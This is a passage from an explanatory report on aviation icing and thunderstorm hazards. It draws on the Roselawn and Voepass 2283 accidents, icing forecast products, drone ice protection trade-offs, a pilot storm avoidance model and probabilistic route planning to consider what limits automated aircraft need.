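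Small drops strike a narrow strip along the front edge of the wing, where designers put the ice protection. Large drops also strike behind that strip and take longer to freeze.

Drops smaller than about 50 microns are ordinary cloud drops, those from 50 to 500 microns are drizzle, and larger ones are rain. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the main report on Roselawn, describes two ways in which supercooled drizzle and rain form. Snow may melt as it falls through a warm layer and then cool again in colder air below, or cloud drops may collide and merge without ever having been ice. The second process produces about a quarter of the freezing drizzle and rain that reaches the ground. It needs no warm layer, so a forecaster who looks only for a warm layer will miss it.

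### American Eagle flight 4184

On 31 October 1994, flight 4184 was flying from Indianapolis to Chicago with 68 people on board. A National Weather Service advisory predicted light to occasionally moderate icing "in cloud and in precipitation" up to 19,000 feet across several states. The forecasters meant "in precipitation" to include freezing drizzle and freezing rain, but no publication readily available to pilots defined the phrase.

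The airline did not normally include such advisories in its crews' weather packages, and it left this one out of the package for flight 4184. A meteorologist at the Chicago control centre predicted only light icing near Roselawn because no pilot had reported anything worse there.

Pilots' icing reports were a poor guide because they reflected the effect on the pilot's own aircraft. The captain of an Airbus A320 waiting nearby saw at least half an inch of ice build up rapidly on a probe, but called it "light" because the aircraft's equipment could cope. The NTSB pointed out that light icing for a large jet could be severe for an ATR. Turbulence reports had the same weakness until airliners began to measure the eddy dissipation rate. The equivalent measurements for icing would be temperature, water content and drop size, but airliners do not routinely report the last two.

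Flight 4184 circled at 10,000 feet for more than half an hour, in air at about −3 °C. At 15:33 the pilots extended the flaps to bring the nose down. Tests after the accident suggested that with the flaps in this position, ice would form a ridge on top of the wing but add little drag, so the crew would have had little warning from a loss of speed. At 15:41 a caution chime sounded, possibly from the ice detector, and the crew switched on the de-icing boots, rubber strips on the front edges that inflate to crack the ice. One pilot mentioned ice at 15:48 and the first officer mentioned it again at 15:55, but neither suggested leaving the area.

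The ridge had formed behind the boots and in front of the ailerons, the hinged panels that control roll. At 15:57, during the descent, a warning sounded that the aircraft was flying too fast for the flaps, and the crew retracted them. The autopilot raised the nose to keep to the selected rate of descent. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed 5 degrees, the airflow separated behind the ridge and forced the right aileron upwards. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right. The stall warning had not sounded, because the wing's angle to the air was still too small to trigger it. The crew briefly stopped the roll, but the airflow separated again. The aircraft hit the ground about 24 seconds after the first roll began, killing everyone on board.

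The NTSB (2002) kept its finding that the forecasts were "substantially correct" and that the crew would not have acted very differently if they had received the advisories. It also found that the crew would probably have left if they had been able to see the ridge. The same forecast would have been no better a basis for software to leave, because the advisory covered several states and the aircraft was approved to fly in icing. Avoiding every area under such an advisory would have stopped much of the region's winter traffic.

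Investigators disagreed with the manufacturer about who should have foreseen the danger. In 1996 the NTSB blamed ATR for not fully telling airlines what it knew about freezing drizzle and rain, and faulted the French and US regulators. ATR and the French regulator replied that earlier incidents had not revealed this effect. ATR wanted the stated cause to be long flight in conditions "for which no airplane is certified", according to the NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002). The NTSB partly accepted the objections, withdrawing its finding that ATR had recognised why the ailerons behaved as they did. It wrote that it would have been prudent for ATR to investigate further.

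After the crash, the FAA told pilots of ATRs and similar aircraft not to use the autopilot in icing conditions, according to ABC News' *Cockpit audio indicates de-icing problems in deadly Brazil plane crash last month*. A pilot flying by hand may feel the controls change as ice builds up, while an autopilot compensates until it reaches its limit. An aircraft without a pilot cannot follow that instruction, so its software would have to monitor the forces on its control surfaces and leave the icing conditions if those forces changed.

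### The drops that certification left out

Regulators approve aircraft for flight in icing within an envelope, a specified range of temperatures, water contents and drop sizes. The ATR's envelope, set by Appendix C of the US design rules, covers median volume diameters of up to 50 microns. The median volume diameter is the drop size at which half of a cloud's water is in larger drops and half in smaller ones. The NTSB estimated that flight 4184 encountered drops of 100 to 2,000 microns.

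In December 1994, ATR flew an ATR 72 behind a tanker that sprayed it with water. Drops with a median diameter of 100 to 140 microns produced a ridge of ice behind the de-icing boots and aileron movements like those in the accident. Ice formed behind the working part of the boots even at 57 microns, just outside the certification envelope. Research from the 1950s had already found diameters of 70 microns or more in ordinary layered clouds.

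The ATR had met every requirement, but the FAA had accepted a limited number of test points, most of them well inside the envelope and none in the near-freezing conditions where water is most likely to run back. The NTSB concluded that no aircraft should be approved to fly in icing worse than its tests covered unless the manufacturer could show in another way that doing so was safe.

In 2014 the FAA added Appendix O, which covers freezing drizzle and freezing rain. It applies to new designs that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have controls, like the ATR's, that the airflow can move. The manufacturer must show either that the aircraft can fly safely in all or some of these conditions, or that the crew can detect them and leave safely. The second option depends on a reliable way to recognise large drops.

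Pilots have few signs of dangerous icing. ATR's manual tells them to look for drops splashing on the windows at temperatures near 0 °C, ice on the unheated side windows, and ice behind the protected part of the wing. Testers recognised the side-window sign only after the accident to flight 4184, so its crew could not have known about it. The NTSB also found that this sign does not always appear. Someone has to look for all of these signs, so an aircraft without a pilot would need cameras and image-recognition software, or a sensor that measures the drops directly.

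### Voepass flight 2283

On 9 August 2024, flight 2283 was flying from Cascavel to São Paulo with 62 people on board. Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA, published its final report on the accident on 23 July 2026. It found that the crew had entered forecast severe icing with a de-icing system they knew to be faulty, and had not carried out the procedures for the alerts that followed.

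A forecast chart showed severe icing between 14,000 and 18,000 feet, and the flight cruised at 17,000. Two official warnings of severe icing between 12,000 and 21,000 feet took effect at 15:30 UTC, about half an hour after takeoff and 52 minutes before the crash. They covered the route and the approach to São Paulo. CENIPA concluded that the captain, the dispatcher and the airline's operations centre had not adequately evaluated the forecasts before departure.

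Forecasters issued 25 such warnings for São Paulo state that month, nearly one a day, and the altitude most often affected was 17,000 feet. A crew that heeded every warning would often have had to fly lower and use more fuel. But safer air was not far below flight 2283. A weather balloon over São Paulo that morning had measured the freezing level at about 12,000 feet.

At 15:15, during the climb, the captain said the de-icing boots had failed. The first officer replied that nobody had recorded the fault in the aircraft's logbook and that they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid ice. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no answer, and the aircraft continued to 17,000 feet. Voepass crews often left faults out of the logbook, and because this one was missing, the airline had cleared the flight without the restrictions a known de-icing failure would have required.

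The aircraft had two devices for detecting ice. One was a probe outside the cockpit, designed to collect ice before any other part and lose it last. The manufacturer told pilots to rely mainly on this probe, which they had to check by eye. The other was an electronic sensor that vibrated more slowly as ice weighed it down. After each detection, the sensor heated itself for 7 seconds and then monitored for new ice for 60 seconds. If ice formed slowly, this cycle could keep the sensor clear while unheated parts of the aircraft kept collecting ice. On flight 2283, the sensor worked and detected ice for much of the cruise.

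A third system estimated how much extra drag the ice was causing. It used the aircraft's weight, speed and engine power to calculate the drag of a clean aircraft, compared this with the actual drag, and gave three alerts:

| Alert | What sets it off in level cruise | On flight 2283 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed low | About 10% more drag and a speed at least 10 knots below expected | 8 times |
| Degraded performance | At least 22% more drag and a speed 15 to 20 knots below expected | Once, 102 seconds before the stall warning |
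| Increase speed | At least 22% more drag and less than 10 knots above the minimum icing speed | Once, 13 seconds before the stall warning |

When the second alert came, drag was 27 percent above normal and the speed was 185 knots, about 20 knots slower than expected. Over the next 89 seconds, drag rose to 44 percent above normal and the speed fell to 171 knots, below the 195-knot minimum in the procedure for severe icing.

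During those 89 seconds the first officer remarked on the ice and offered to switch on the de-icing, and the captain replied that it wasn't working. They then read the descent checklist. A controller told them to stay at 17,000 feet for another two minutes because of traffic below. The pilots could have descended at once if they had declared an emergency, but they did not declare one. The aircraft stalled in a turn and fell in a flat spin, turning five times in 68 seconds and killing everyone on board when it crashed.

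### Alerts that people stop noticing

CENIPA found that Voepass crews had come to treat the first drag alert as routine. The airline often flew its ATRs too high to reach the expected cruise speed, so they met the alert's speed condition from the start of the cruise, and a small rise in drag was enough to set it off. On flight 2283, all eight of these alerts were correct by the manufacturer's definition. But the procedure for the alert only required crews to monitor their speed and the icing, and most earlier alerts had led to nothing serious.

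A simple automatic rule could have helped here, because software does not become used to alerts. The rule could have prevented the aircraft from entering forecast severe icing with a de-icing fault, or required an immediate descent at the second alert. The aircraft's computers could store faults from up to nine flights, so an automated dispatch system could have checked those records without relying on pilots' logbook entries.

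Following every alert automatically would also have drawbacks. If a fleet regularly flew below its expected speed, as Voepass's did, each small change in drag could send an aircraft to a new altitude. ATR has since changed the system to measure speed against the minimum for icing, and to leave the first two alerts on for a minute after the conditions end so that they flicker less. In a simulation of flight 2283, the new version gave a degraded-performance alert about 27 minutes before the one the crew received, and nearly half an hour before the stall warning.

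A drag monitor would probably have helped less at Roselawn. The ridge of ice there added little drag before it disturbed the airflow over the aileron, and the aircraft went out of control without first becoming dangerously slow. An automated aircraft needs to monitor both its drag and the behaviour of its controls.

CENIPA also criticised the operations centre for giving the crew no weather updates in flight, although Brazilian rules then required the dispatcher to pass on new information. In January 2026 Brazil's regulator changed the rule so that the captain must seek the information. CENIPA asked the regulator to review that decision. On an aircraft with no captain on board, the remote supervisor or the software would have to seek it instead.

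### Forecasting the liquid water

The forecasting method in use in 1994 could identify layers cold and humid enough for icing, but could not predict the amount of liquid water or the size of the drops. After the Roselawn accident, NCAR ran one of the most advanced models available, but even that did not indicate freezing drizzle or freezing rain near the accident.

Ground radar held some of the missing information. The strength of an echo depends on the sixth power of a drop's diameter, while the drop's mass depends on the third power. If all the drops are the same size, their diameter D in millimetres follows from

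D³ = 0.00052 × Z ÷ W,

where Z is the radar reflectivity in linear units and W is the water content in grams per cubic metre. An echo of 10 dBZ has a Z of 10. If W is 0.1, the drops are about 370 microns across, and if W is 1, about 170. A tenfold error in the water content therefore changes the diameter by a factor of only about two. The NTSB used radar data in a similar way to estimate the drops that flight 4184 met. But the calculation assumes that the echo comes from liquid drops, and snow can produce an echo just as strong.

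NCAR later developed the Current Icing Product, which combines several kinds of evidence. It works roughly like this:

1. Satellite images and ground stations show where there is cloud and how high its top is.
2. A weather model supplies the temperature and humidity at each level inside the cloud.
3. The software gives the temperature, the humidity and the cloud-top temperature a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores. A very cold top scores low, because it probably produces snow that uses up the liquid water below.
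4. Pilot reports, radar and the model's rising air and liquid water then raise or lower the result.

If the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the starting value is their product, 0.50. A single score near zero brings the starting value close to zero, so there is no warning for air that is cold enough for icing but too dry. The Current Icing Product also estimates how severe the icing will be and whether large drops are likely. Its companion, the Forecast Icing Product, forecasts icing hours ahead, so it has to use clouds predicted by the model instead of satellite observations.

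The Domestic Aviation Forecast System of 2026 bases both its icing and turbulence guidance on the HRRR. The HRRR's 3 km grid can represent rising air over a ridge or in a narrow band of cloud better than the coarser grids of earlier products, but drop size remains uncertain.

Icing forecasts are harder to score than turbulence forecasts. Airliners report smooth air automatically, but pilots seldom report finding no ice. Researchers can therefore estimate the detection rate from reports of ice, but they have much less evidence from which to estimate the false-positive rate.

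Research flights can fill part of the gap by measuring the drops directly. In early 2019, for the FAA-sponsored ICICLE campaign, a Canadian research aircraft recorded drop sizes and water content in winter clouds around the Great Lakes. Developers can check warnings of large drops against such measurements, but the measurements cover only the clouds that one aircraft flew through.

High-altitude ice crystals are a separate hazard. They occur mainly in and around the tops of large storms, at the altitudes where jets cruise, and airborne radar detects them poorly. They bounce off a cold wing, but inside a warm engine they can melt and refreeze, causing a loss of power. They can also block the tubes that measure airspeed, as they did on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Because the crystals can block several tubes at once, an automated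 aircraft would need another way to estimate its speed.

### Why ice affects small drones sooner

A centimetre of ice changes the shape of a small wing far more than that of a large one. On a drone's wing that measures 25 cm from front to back, the ice equals 4 percent of that length, compared with 0.4 percent on a wing that measures 2.5 metres. A thin wing also catches a larger share of the drops in its path, because the air parts only a short distance ahead of it, giving the drops less time to turn aside.

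A hypothetical 15 kg drone has a wing 3 metres long and 3 cm thick, and flies at 25 metres per second through cloud with half a gram of liquid water per cubic metre. Each second, the wing sweeps through 2.25 cubic metres of air containing 1.1 grams of water. If half of that water hits the wing and freezes, the drone collects about 340 grams of ice in ten minutes. The ice adds only about 2 percent to the drone's weight, but it forms a rough layer about 4 mm thick on the leading edge, where the wing's shape matters most.

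The propeller also collects ice, so thrust can fall while drag rises. An airliner can often use reserve power to climb or hold its speed, but a small drone may have little to spare. If the air is below freezing all the way to the ground, the drone also cannot descend into warmer air, an option flight 2283 had.

### Staying out or carrying protection

An operator can keep its drones away from possible ice or equip them to fly through it. Avoidance adds no weight, but it means cancelling flights. Suppose 50 of 1,000 winter flights would encounter ice, and a forecast has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The operator cancels 40 of the flights that would have encountered ice and 95 that would not have, and ten aircraft still fly into ice.

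Protecting the drone above from ice by evaporating all the water that hits its wing would take about 1,400 watts, at about 2,500 joules per gram of water, even before counting the heat lost to the passing air. Level flight takes only about 510 watts if the drone's lift is 12 times its drag and its motor and propeller are 60 percent efficient. Ten minutes of this protection would use 233 watt-hours, nearly half the energy of an hour of flying. With batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram, that adds about 1.2 kg, or 8 percent of the drone's weight, not counting the heaters.

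A system that lets a little ice form and then melts it loose needs much less energy, because it only melts the layer touching the wing. But it has to detect the ice and switch on at the right time, and the propeller needs its own protection. For a drone that makes short flights and can wait an hour, avoiding ice is probably cheaper. Protection makes more sense for a long flight that cannot easily turn back, or for an operator in a region where cold cloud lasts for days.

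Either choice still requires a limit. US and Brazilian airline rules forbid continuing a flight in icing that, "in the opinion of" the captain or the dispatcher, might affect safety. If an automated system makes that decision, it needs numerical limits, such as the highest acceptable probability of ice before takeoff and the increase in drag at which the aircraft must leave the icing. Ice protection allows higher limits, but only for the drop sizes its designers tested.

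## A model of how pilots decide to avoid storms

US and Brazilian airline rules leave many weather decisions to the captain's judgment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, uses flight records to predict when a pilot will leave the planned route to avoid a storm. Its Convective Weather Avoidance Model predicts nearly two-thirds of the detours that pilots make at cruising altitude. The same approach fails near airports, because pilots there fly through almost any weather. The model is useful to controllers, who need to know what pilots will do, but it is a poor guide to what is safe for an automated aircraft.

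### Matching flights with storms

DeLaura and Evans (2006), in *An Exploratory Study of Modeling Enroute Pilot Convective Storm Flight Deviation Behavior*, built the first version from flights above 25,000 feet over two parts of the US Midwest on five stormy days in 2003. They worked in four steps:

1. They took each flight's route from its flight plan and calculated where the aircraft would have been at each moment if it had followed that route at its actual speed.
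2. They used a day without storms to measure how far aircraft normally stray. Around southern Indiana, nine in ten flights stayed within an average of 12 km of their plans once obvious shortcuts were left out, so a larger average distance counted as a deviation.
3. They picked out the flights whose planned route crossed rain or high storm tops for at least two minutes.
4. Software labelled each of these encounters as a deviation or not, and an analyst checked the labels against maps of the weather and the aircraft's track.

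The last step matters because a flight track does not show why a pilot turned. Around southern Indiana, the analyst could confirm the label for only 490 of 595 encounters. Pilots deviated in 248 of those 490.

The researchers then tried 31 measures of the weather along the planned route. The best predictor was the aircraft's height above or below the echo top, the greatest height at which ground radar still detects a clear echo. In one typical model, predictions from this measure alone were wrong for 24 percent of encounters. Adding the share of the surrounding 60 km with rain of at least level 3 on the six-level US scale (41 dBZ or more, roughly moderate to heavy rain) reduced the error to 21 percent. Adding three more inputs, including lightning, did not help. About half the pilots deviated, so always guessing the same answer would have been wrong about half the time.

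More than 70 percent of pilots stayed on course when the storm tops were at least 6,000 feet below them. Of those who went around a storm, about three-quarters passed within 25 km of the edge of its level 3 rain, inside the FAA's 20-mile (32 km) margin for storms with intense echoes.

DeLaura and Evans could not build a model for their other area, in northern Ohio. Its storms were weak and surrounded by wide areas of ordinary rain, and aircraft there strayed up to twice as far from their planned routes even in clear weather. Neither the software nor the analyst could easily identify which turns were due to weather.

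### Turning past flights into a probability map

The model produces a map called the Weather Avoidance Field, which gives the probability that a pilot at a given altitude will avoid each point. *Assessment and Interpretation of En Route Weather Avoidance Fields* (Matthews and DeLaura, 2010) describes how the software makes the map. For each point, the software calculates the rain coverage and the difference between the flight altitude and the storm tops, then looks up in a table how often pilots deviated in similar conditions. For example, if 18 of 40 past flights deviated when they were about 2,000 feet above the storm tops with heavy rain over a third of the area, the map shows 45 percent. Some combinations of height and rain have few or no past flights, so the developers smooth the table and fill its gaps from neighbouring entries.

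For each point, the original version uses the 90th percentile of the echo tops in a surrounding 16 km square, rather than the echo top at the point itself. This limits the effect of a single odd radar reading and puts a buffer around each storm, similar to the margin pilots leave. A version without this smoothing predicted pilots' choices less well, but the smoothing can also hide a narrow gap between two storms.

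### How often the model is wrong

Matthews and DeLaura tested the map on 5,235 encounters from 12 days between 2006 and 2008. They counted a deviation as predicted if its probability reached 70 percent anywhere on the planned route through the storm.

| | Pilot deviated | Pilot did not deviate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model predicted a deviation | 998 | 314 |
| Model predicted no deviation | 566 | 3,357 |

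The model predicted 64 percent of the deviations pilots made, and it wrongly predicted a deviation in 9 percent of the encounters where they made none. When it predicted a deviation, it was right 76 percent of the time. It classified about 83 percent of all encounters correctly, but a model that never predicted a deviation would have been right in about 70 percent. These scores assume that the weather is known. With forecasts one or two hours old, the model usually did worse, though on some days the forecasts were accurate enough that it did just as well.

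Many of the model's errors come from weather that looks alike on radar but that pilots treat differently. Of the 314 deviations it wrongly predicted, 73 involved stratiform rain, which is steady and has weak air currents. Pilots flew through it, although its high tops and broad area made it resemble a storm. In another 80 cases, pilots steered around the weather, but by too little to count as a deviation. Of the 566 deviations the model missed, 323 were around small isolated cells or were made by pilots who avoided all weather. Another 120 were around storm anvils, which pilots know are rough but which return only a weak radar echo.

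Pilots also seem to weigh the storm against the length of the detour. On 1 June 2006, two aircraft approached the same severe storm at similar altitudes. One aircraft's route ran the whole length of the storm, and its pilot avoided the storm with a small turn that added less than a minute. The other aircraft was climbing out of Chicago on a route straight across the storm, and going around would have required a long detour. Its pilot flew through, turning slightly to miss the highest tops. Matthews and DeLaura inferred these motives from the flight tracks and did not interview the pilots. If they are right, a weather map alone could not have predicted both choices.

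### Flying through storms near Dallas–Fort Worth

Pilots behave differently when they are about to land. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, studied about 4,300 arrivals at the two main Dallas–Fort Worth airports over 63 hours of stormy weather in 1997. Of these aircraft, 1,279 met storm cells, some more than once, for a total of 1,952 encounters. Pilots flew through the cell in 1,310 encounters and around it in 642.

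Many of the cells they flew through were weak. For rain of level 3 or higher, the choice depended strongly on the circumstances:

| Circumstances of the encounter | Flew through |
|---|---:|
| Within 25 km of the airport | 266 of 297 (90%) |
| Farther than 25 km from the airport | 157 of 611 (26%) |
| Another aircraft had used the route in the past ten minutes | 344 of 610 (56%) |
| No aircraft had used the route in the past ten minutes | 79 of 298 (27%) |
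| Farther than 25 km, more than 15 minutes late | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Farther than 25 km, not late | 31 of 175 (18%) |

Some pilots near the airport flew through level 5 storms. Pilots have little room to turn there, and leaving the landing sequence can mean a much longer flight. They are also busier, and their radar picks up more clutter from the ground. Three years later, *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace above Memphis, Tennessee* (Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak, 2002) still called it a "surprising fact" that airliners so often fly through storms near their destinations.

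Within 25 km of the airport, more than 90 percent of pilots following another aircraft flew through heavy rain, compared with 43 percent of those with no recent aircraft ahead. Being close to the airport therefore does not explain the effect of following another aircraft. The pilots behind may have heard that the ride was acceptable, but Rhoda and Pawlak did not collect radio recordings. Both aircraft may also have gone through because that part of the storm was mild. The effect of lateness is similarly uncertain, since an aircraft may be late because storms have already blocked easier routes.

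Pilots also deviated less often after dark. They deviated in 60 percent of encounters with frequent-lightning cells by day and 31 percent by night, although lightning is easier to see at night. The night figure comes from only 42 encounters. Rhoda and Pawlak suggest that pilots may rely on how a storm looks in daylight, or may be unable to tell at night which cloud the flashes come from. They found no significant difference between airlines.

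Rhoda and Pawlak trained a neural network to predict these choices from the amount of water in the storm, the rain in the surrounding area and the distance to the airport. On encounters not used in training, it was wrong 8 percent of the time. Much of that success came from easy cases near the airport, where the network predicted that every pilot would fly through. It had no skill there and gave a low probability of deviation even for the most intense storms. Farther out, its error rate was 15 percent, barely better than the 17 percent from a single cut-off on the amount of water.

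### What pilots see, feel and hear

Airline crews use the view from the window and the motion they feel to find a way around storms, as Stough describes in *Aircraft Weather Mitigation for the Next Generation Air Transportation System*, but a model built on ground radar lacks both. To find out how much this matters, researchers from Lincoln Laboratory and NASA flew a small research jet in and around storms over the upper Midwest in summer 2008. They recorded the jet's movements, its radar display, cockpit video and the pilots' remarks.

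Pilots could sometimes see a gap between storms more easily from the window than on radar. Crowe, DeLaura and Matthews, in *Use of Aircraft-Based Data to Evaluate Factors in Pilot Decision Making*, describe a flight on 14 August on which the pilots saw a gap between two cells that was hard to find on either the aircraft's radar or the ground radar. The avoidance map gave an 80 percent chance that a pilot would stay away. The pilot said he would take passengers through, and the ride was smooth.

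About ten minutes later the crew returned to the same gap, 4,000 feet higher. It had closed at that altitude, and they met moderate turbulence. On a third pass, at 41,000 feet, they expected to clear the nearer of two cells easily. Within two minutes its top had risen into view ahead of them and they had to turn sharply. This was the roughest moment of the flight. Earlier, the pilot had mistaken harmless high cloud for a turbulent anvil. These were experienced crews looking for storms in daylight, with observers on board and help from the ground. They still misjudged what they saw, whereas the crew of SQ321 saw no threatening cloud.

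The bumps pilots feel can also warn them of a storm, but not reliably. *Comparing Convective Weather Avoidance Models and Aircraft-Based Data* (DeLaura, Crowe and colleagues, 2009) reports that on one flight the bumps began two or three minutes before the aircraft reached the core of a storm. Later the crew turned back from a stronger cell as the turbulence grew. On the next flight the aircraft went from smooth air almost directly into a severe core. An automated aircraft would lose little of this warning, because its motion sensors can detect the same bumps and software can turn it back when they exceed a limit.

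Radio reports from aircraft ahead give direct evidence about the air that radar cannot always provide, but they go out of date quickly. Rhoda and Pawlak counted an aircraft as following another if it came no more than ten minutes later, which is about how long the gap on 14 August took to close.

### Teaching a machine from pilots' choices

Engineers could try to give an automated aircraft a pilot's judgement by training its software on thousands of pilots' choices. But the software would learn what pilots accept, which may not be safe. From the Dallas–Fort Worth data, it would learn to fly through nearly any storm close to the runway, where an aircraft has the least height to recover from a microburst.

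Software trained on pilots' decisions would also learn from pressures unrelated to the weather, such as running late. Rhoda and Pawlak knew whether the aircraft was late in 211 encounters with heavy rain far from the airport. Pilots flew through the rain in 45 of them. Software trained on all 211, without data on which aircraft were late, would estimate that pilots fly through 21 percent of the time. For aircraft that were not late, the figure was 18 percent. The software would therefore copy some of the late crews' risk-taking even on a flight with no schedule to keep.

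The training records include pilots' choices but not the outcomes. A flight through a storm that injured a flight attendant counts the same as a smooth one. The choices also come from airliner pilots, and a small drone may not survive air that an airliner can cross safely.

As with turbulence reports, flights that turned away provide no measurement of the air they avoided. DeLaura and colleagues note that pilots may have avoided air that was "easily passable", or flown through air they would rather have avoided. On one of the 2008 flights, the research pilot saw a line of storms on the displays and said he would normally go around it. The crew flew through it for the experiment, and he found it less rough than he had expected.

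The flights that went through storms don't show what the flights that turned away would have met, because the pilots who went through may have had a good reason to do so. Suppose 100 aircraft approach storms that look identical on radar, and 20 of the pilots can see a clear gap. Those 20 fly through smoothly and the other 80 turn away, so the data contain 20 crossings, all smooth. Software that has only the radar picture would classify such storms as safe, and could send later aircraft into the kind of air that the 80 pilots avoided.

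The 2008 flights suggest that pilots' choices contain information about turbulence, since the aircraft met moderate turbulence only where the map's probability was above 70 percent. But the map gave similar probabilities, roughly 40 to 80 percent, to smooth stratiform rain and to rough air in the anvils. DeLaura and colleagues proposed also using turbulence measurements from airliners to distinguish the two.

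*Relationships between Convection and Commercial Aircraft Turbulence Reports* compares storms with the automatic turbulence (EDR) reports that airliners made above 20,000 feet. Aircraft were more likely to encounter moderate or worse turbulence within 20 miles of a storm, and turbulence was more common around larger and more intense storms. These findings support the FAA's advice with measurements of the air rather than pilots' habits.

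These reports still don't cover the air that every pilot avoided, and ground radar can fill that gap only where there is rain. The research jet flew through some of the most intense echoes and met nothing worse than moderate turbulence. DeLaura and colleagues warned pilots not to take this as permission to do the same, and four flights are far too few to rule out rare severe turbulence. Hail and lightning are also reasons to stay away, and they would need to be measured separately.

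Measured hazards and the aircraft's strength are therefore a better basis for an automated aircraft's limits than pilots' choices. Engineers could still use those choices as a check. If most pilots avoid air that measures as smooth, engineers should find out why before they let the aircraft fly there.

### How controllers use the model

The model's weaknesses as a guide to safety matter much less in air traffic control. A pilot who asks to leave the route makes it harder for the controller to keep aircraft apart. The FAA's *Translation Products* therefore treats predicting pilots' behaviour as the first step in predicting storm delays. A model that learns what pilots accept suits this purpose, even when the pilots are taking a risk.

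The model now feeds several tools for traffic managers, including the Route Availability Planning Tool and Dynamic Routes for Arrivals in Weather, a system for rerouting arrivals (Peevey, Layne and colleagues, 2024, *Assessment of the Convective Weather Avoidance Model Upgrade*). Aircraft on short or low routes usually fly below the storm tops, where the height difference that predicts pilots' decisions well at cruising altitude is of little use. Campbell and DeLaura (2011), in *Convective Weather Avoidance Modeling in Low-Altitude Airspace*, extended the model to cover these flights.

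Other products make the map easier to use. *Convective Weather Avoidance Polygon (CWAP) Algorithm Improvements and Applications* (Bickmeier, DeLaura and Ishutkina, 2016) draws outlines around the storms that pilots tend to avoid. *Translating Convective Weather Forecasts into Strategic Traffic Management Decision Aids* (Matthews, Veillette and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much traffic can still pass through a stormy area, and its estimates agreed with measured traffic flows.

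The FAA's *NWP Products* describes a new system, the NextGen Weather Processor, that produces avoidance maps and "fly vs no-fly" outlines for up to eight hours ahead. The FAA's *NAS Enterprise Architecture Infrastructure Roadmaps* lists the system as planned, so it may not yet be fully in service. Eight hours ahead, the maps can help a traffic manager estimate how many flights a region can handle, but they cannot show a pilot or an automated aircraft which gap between storms to fly through.

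Lincoln Laboratory has also retrained the model with machine learning (Mattioli, Matthews and colleagues, 2020, *Improvements to Convective Weather Avoidance Modeling Using Supervised Learning*). A neural network replaces the lookup table. Analysts no longer have to label flights by hand, because software calculates how unusual each aircraft's distance from its planned route is.

Peevey and colleagues compared the new version with the old one over the summer of 2019. They did not try to work out why any single pilot turned. For all the places with a given probability on the map, they compared the number of flights with the usual number at that time of day and day of the week:

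avoidance = 1 − actual flights ÷ usual flights.

If 300 flights usually cross such places and only 115 do, avoidance is 62 percent. By this measure, the new version detected more avoidance than the old one at almost all hours. But it also gave more false alarms during the afternoon and early evening, when storms and traffic peak. Its overall score in those hours was generally lower than the old version's, even though it used current observations and the old version used a one-hour forecast.

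## Planning a route when the storm forecast is uncertain

Software can plan a route around storms without copying pilots. It can measure how wrong past storm forecasts were, turn those errors into probabilities, and calculate the route most likely to stay clear. *On Maximizing Safety in Stochastic Aircraft Trajectory Planning with Uncertain Thunderstorm Development* (Hentzen, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to simulated flights over eastern Spain and the Balearic Sea. The planner avoided the storms, but it took between 25 minutes and four and a half hours to turn a 40-minute forecast into a route. Newer methods need seconds or less, so computing time is now a smaller obstacle than knowing whether the probabilities are right, especially the small ones.

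### Measuring the forecast's errors

Spain's weather agency publishes a storm nowcast every ten minutes. The nowcast lists the centre, edges, speed and direction of each storm cell, and predicts where the centre will be at ten-minute intervals over the next hour. It doesn't include the uncertainty in those positions or predict whether the cell will grow or shrink.

Hentzen and colleagues compared 720 of these nowcasts, from five days in December 2016, with the storms radar later observed. For each lead time, they recorded the distance between the predicted and true storm centres. They stopped at a lead time of 40 minutes because too few cells lasted longer.

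The errors fitted a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has more large errors. With a standard deviation of σ, the chance that an error in one direction exceeds x is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(x/s)), where s = 0.55σ.

If σ is 5 km, 0.9 percent of errors are larger than 15 km in either direction, compared with 0.3 percent under a normal distribution. A planner that used a normal distribution would therefore underestimate by a factor of three how often a storm is this far from its forecast position.

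The researchers treated growth the same way. They measured how much each cell's width and height changed between nowcasts, and found that large cells grew or shrank faster than small ones.

### A map of storm probabilities

The software turns these errors into a map for each future moment:

1. It groups cells that are close together and moving in similar directions.
2. It moves each cell to its predicted position plus a random error, and makes it larger or smaller by a random amount.
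3. It draws the smallest ellipse that encloses each group.
4. It repeats the second and third steps 100 or 500 times with new random numbers.

If 30 of 100 ellipses for one group cover a point, that group has a 30 percent chance of being there. If a second group has a 20 percent chance of covering the same point, the software multiplies the chances that each group misses it (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a combined storm probability of 44 percent.

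Hentzen and colleagues grouped the storm cells partly because avoiding each one separately would mean turning every few minutes. Grouping also gives some protection against cells that haven't formed yet, because new cells often form among existing ones. In one 30-minute forecast, the high-probability areas included cells that had formed after the nowcast.

### Working backwards from the waypoint

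The model of the aircraft is simple. It flies at a constant altitude and an airspeed of 792 km/h, and every two minutes it can turn left, turn right or go straight. If θ is its heading and v its airspeed, then

new x = x + Δt × (v cos θ + wind) + random error,

with a matching equation for y. The heading changes by the turn rate times Δt, plus another random error. The aircraft covers 26.4 km in each step, and the random errors keep it within 1.74 km of that 95 percent of the time.

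The planner maximises the probability that the aircraft reaches a waypoint before a deadline without first entering a storm. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. Checking every sequence of turns would take too long, since 20 steps with three choices each give about 3.5 billion sequences, so the software works backwards from the deadline.

At the deadline, a position has a value of 1 if it is at the waypoint and 0 if it is anywhere else. At each earlier step, the waypoint still has a value of 1, and any other position has the value

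V = (1 − p) × the highest expected V at the next step,

where p is the storm probability at that position and time. The software works out the expected value for left, right and straight, and stores the best action.

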